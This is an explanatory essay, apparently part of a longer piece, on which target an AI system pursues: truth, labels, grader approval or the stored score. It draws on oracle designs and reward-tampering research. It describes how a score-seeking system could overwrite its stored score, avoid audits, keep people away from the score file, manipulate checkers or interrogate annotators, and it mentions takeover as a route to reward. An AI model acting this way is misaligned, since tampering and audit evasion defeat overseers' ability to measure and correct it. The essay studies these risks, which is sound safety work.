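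Redwood Research thinks it would be nearly impossible for a system to take over the world with a single action, so one that cares only about its current action might be safer. Taking over is a much more plausible way to get reward if the system treats its whole period of use as one episode. But a system that cares only about its current action can be hard to distinguish in training from one that cares about the whole episode, because language models usually receive a single reward at the end of an episode and each action gets credit for that same total.

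Scope also matters for designs that limit what a system can say. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) discusses oracles, AI systems that can act only by answering questions. One of its designs must choose each answer from a short list that people consider safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke insist that this oracle should pursue only the reward for its next answer, because a series of safe answers could add up to a dangerous message. For example, if people trust every 5-bit message, two such messages together can express 1,024 possibilities, and nobody has established that all of those are safe.

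### Information, computing power and protection

Systems with different targets might all study before they answer, but they would study different things. Everitt and colleagues' *Agent Incentives* shows that a variable can be worth observing only if it gives the agent information about its utility that it doesn't already have. Suppose a system has learned for certain that the library's website went down. Learning what the annotator believes would then give it no more information about the truth, but would still help it predict the label.

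| Target | Most useful information | Main use of extra computing power | What the system might protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The condition of the website | Simulating the website | Its ability to investigate later questions |
| Label match | What the annotator will check and record | Predicting the annotator | A favorable label, if someone might revise it |
| Approval | What the grader believes and finds convincing | Finding a persuasive explanation | A favorable verdict, if someone might review it |
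| Stored score | How the software records and checks scores | Finding faults and avoiding audits | The number itself |

A system that aims for true answers could need the most computing power. Suppose halving its remaining errors always takes ten times as much computation. Improving from 0.85 to just above 0.99 requires four halvings, and so 10,000 times as much computation. Overwriting the stored score gets to 0.99 with a single edit. A system seeking the truth can stop computing if it finds a proof, but questions about the weather or the economy may never be fully settled. When the target is the label or the grader's verdict, more study eventually stops helping, because it can't predict a random typing error.

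A stored score needs more protection than a true answer because it can change for as long as somebody has access to the file. A mathematical answer stays true without anyone guarding it, and a forecast that the website will fail by Friday needs no protection after Friday. A system that wanted its stored score to stay high indefinitely would have a lasting reason to keep people away, like the reward-maximizing agent with a delusion box. If the goal covered only the number used in the next update, that reason would disappear after the update.

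A system can also do harm while seeking information. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn the user's preferences. A system that wanted to match labels could interrogate its annotators the same way.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, is meant to stop a system from influencing the world through its answers. After the oracle answers a question, a random draw decides what happens next. Usually the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. Occasionally there is an "erasure", and nobody ever reads it. An automatic checker waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The reward is

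R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule that compares the answer *o* with the outcome F. To maximize its expected reward, the oracle has to give its best prediction of F for the case where nobody reads the answer. Erasures can be rare. If they happen 1% of the time, every possible answer has its expected reward multiplied by 0.01, and the best answer stays the same.

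The oracle would answer the bank question by estimating the chance of a run if the newspaper printed nothing. A forecast of 100% could cause a run only if people read it, and in that case the oracle would get no reward. In the influence diagram, the path from answer to outcome to reward is always broken, because reading the answer removes the arrow from outcome to reward and erasing it removes the arrow from answer to outcome.

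Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network's errors fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on the ones people read. If a company would have made 6 with its forecast unread, the trained network predicts 6, but the company makes 7.8 once people read the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. The oracle avoids such self-fulfilling answers, but its answers can be wrong by the time people use them.

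Some of the actions in the library example would still work. Flooding the website with traffic would make "yes" true during an erasure, so the design requires that the oracle can act only through its answers. If the oracle can manipulate the checker, it still has a reason to change the score. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict what people would do after reading the second one's answer.

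The checker must also be able to settle each question without anyone reading the answer. To find out whether a medical treatment works, for example, people would have to test it even after an erasure. If the oracle's goal extends to later episodes, it could make future questions easier through an answer that people do read.

The design works best on a system that aims for the stored score in the current episode, because that system gains nothing from an answer people read. It works less well on a system that aims for true answers. If people read a forecast of bankruptcy and the company fails as a result, the forecast is true whether or not anyone scores it. Training with erasures never rewards the system for making a forecast come true, but it doesn't penalize it either, because every answer people read gets a score of 0.

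### Targets without a grader

After training, people may use a system for years without anyone grading its answers. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and colleagues call the utility of such a system "a kind of fiction". Its weights are fixed and it receives no reward, but they expect it to act as if it were still optimizing the reward from training. They also say that a system trained on independent labels keeps acting as if its answers don't affect the outcome, even when they do. This prediction fits a system that learned to predict what would happen regardless of its answers. But training on past events would equally reward a system whose goal was to make its answers come true, because it couldn't change those events.

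Truth is the only target that clearly still exists without a grader. Suppose a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together, and research published since training has shown that they aren't. A system that aims for truth should warn the doctor if it knows about the research.

Nobody will write a label for this question, so a system with the goal of matching labels would have to match a hypothetical one. If that is the label the original annotators would have given, the system calls the combination safe. If it is the label annotators would give today, the system gives the warning. The training labels would have fitted both versions of the goal, because the annotators' knowledge was current when they wrote those labels.

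After training, a system that aims for grader approval might try to satisfy the doctor, a program that monitors its answers, or the grader it remembers from training. If the doctor hopes to hear that the combination is safe but the old grader would have required a warning, these goals lead to different answers. The o3 checkpoints show that a model can act on beliefs about a grader it has only read about, so a grader may influence a system's answers without being present.

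Once training ends, there may be no stored score. Redwood Research considers it unclear what a reward-seeker does if no reward appears in its picture of the world. Developers might continue training the system while people use it, in which case there would still be a score to seek. The system might also act as though it were still in training because it can't rule this out. If it cared only about the score, even a small chance of training would be enough, because its choice would affect its goal only if someone stored a score. If it were certain that nobody would, every answer would serve its goal equally well, and its habits or other motives would determine what it told the doctor.
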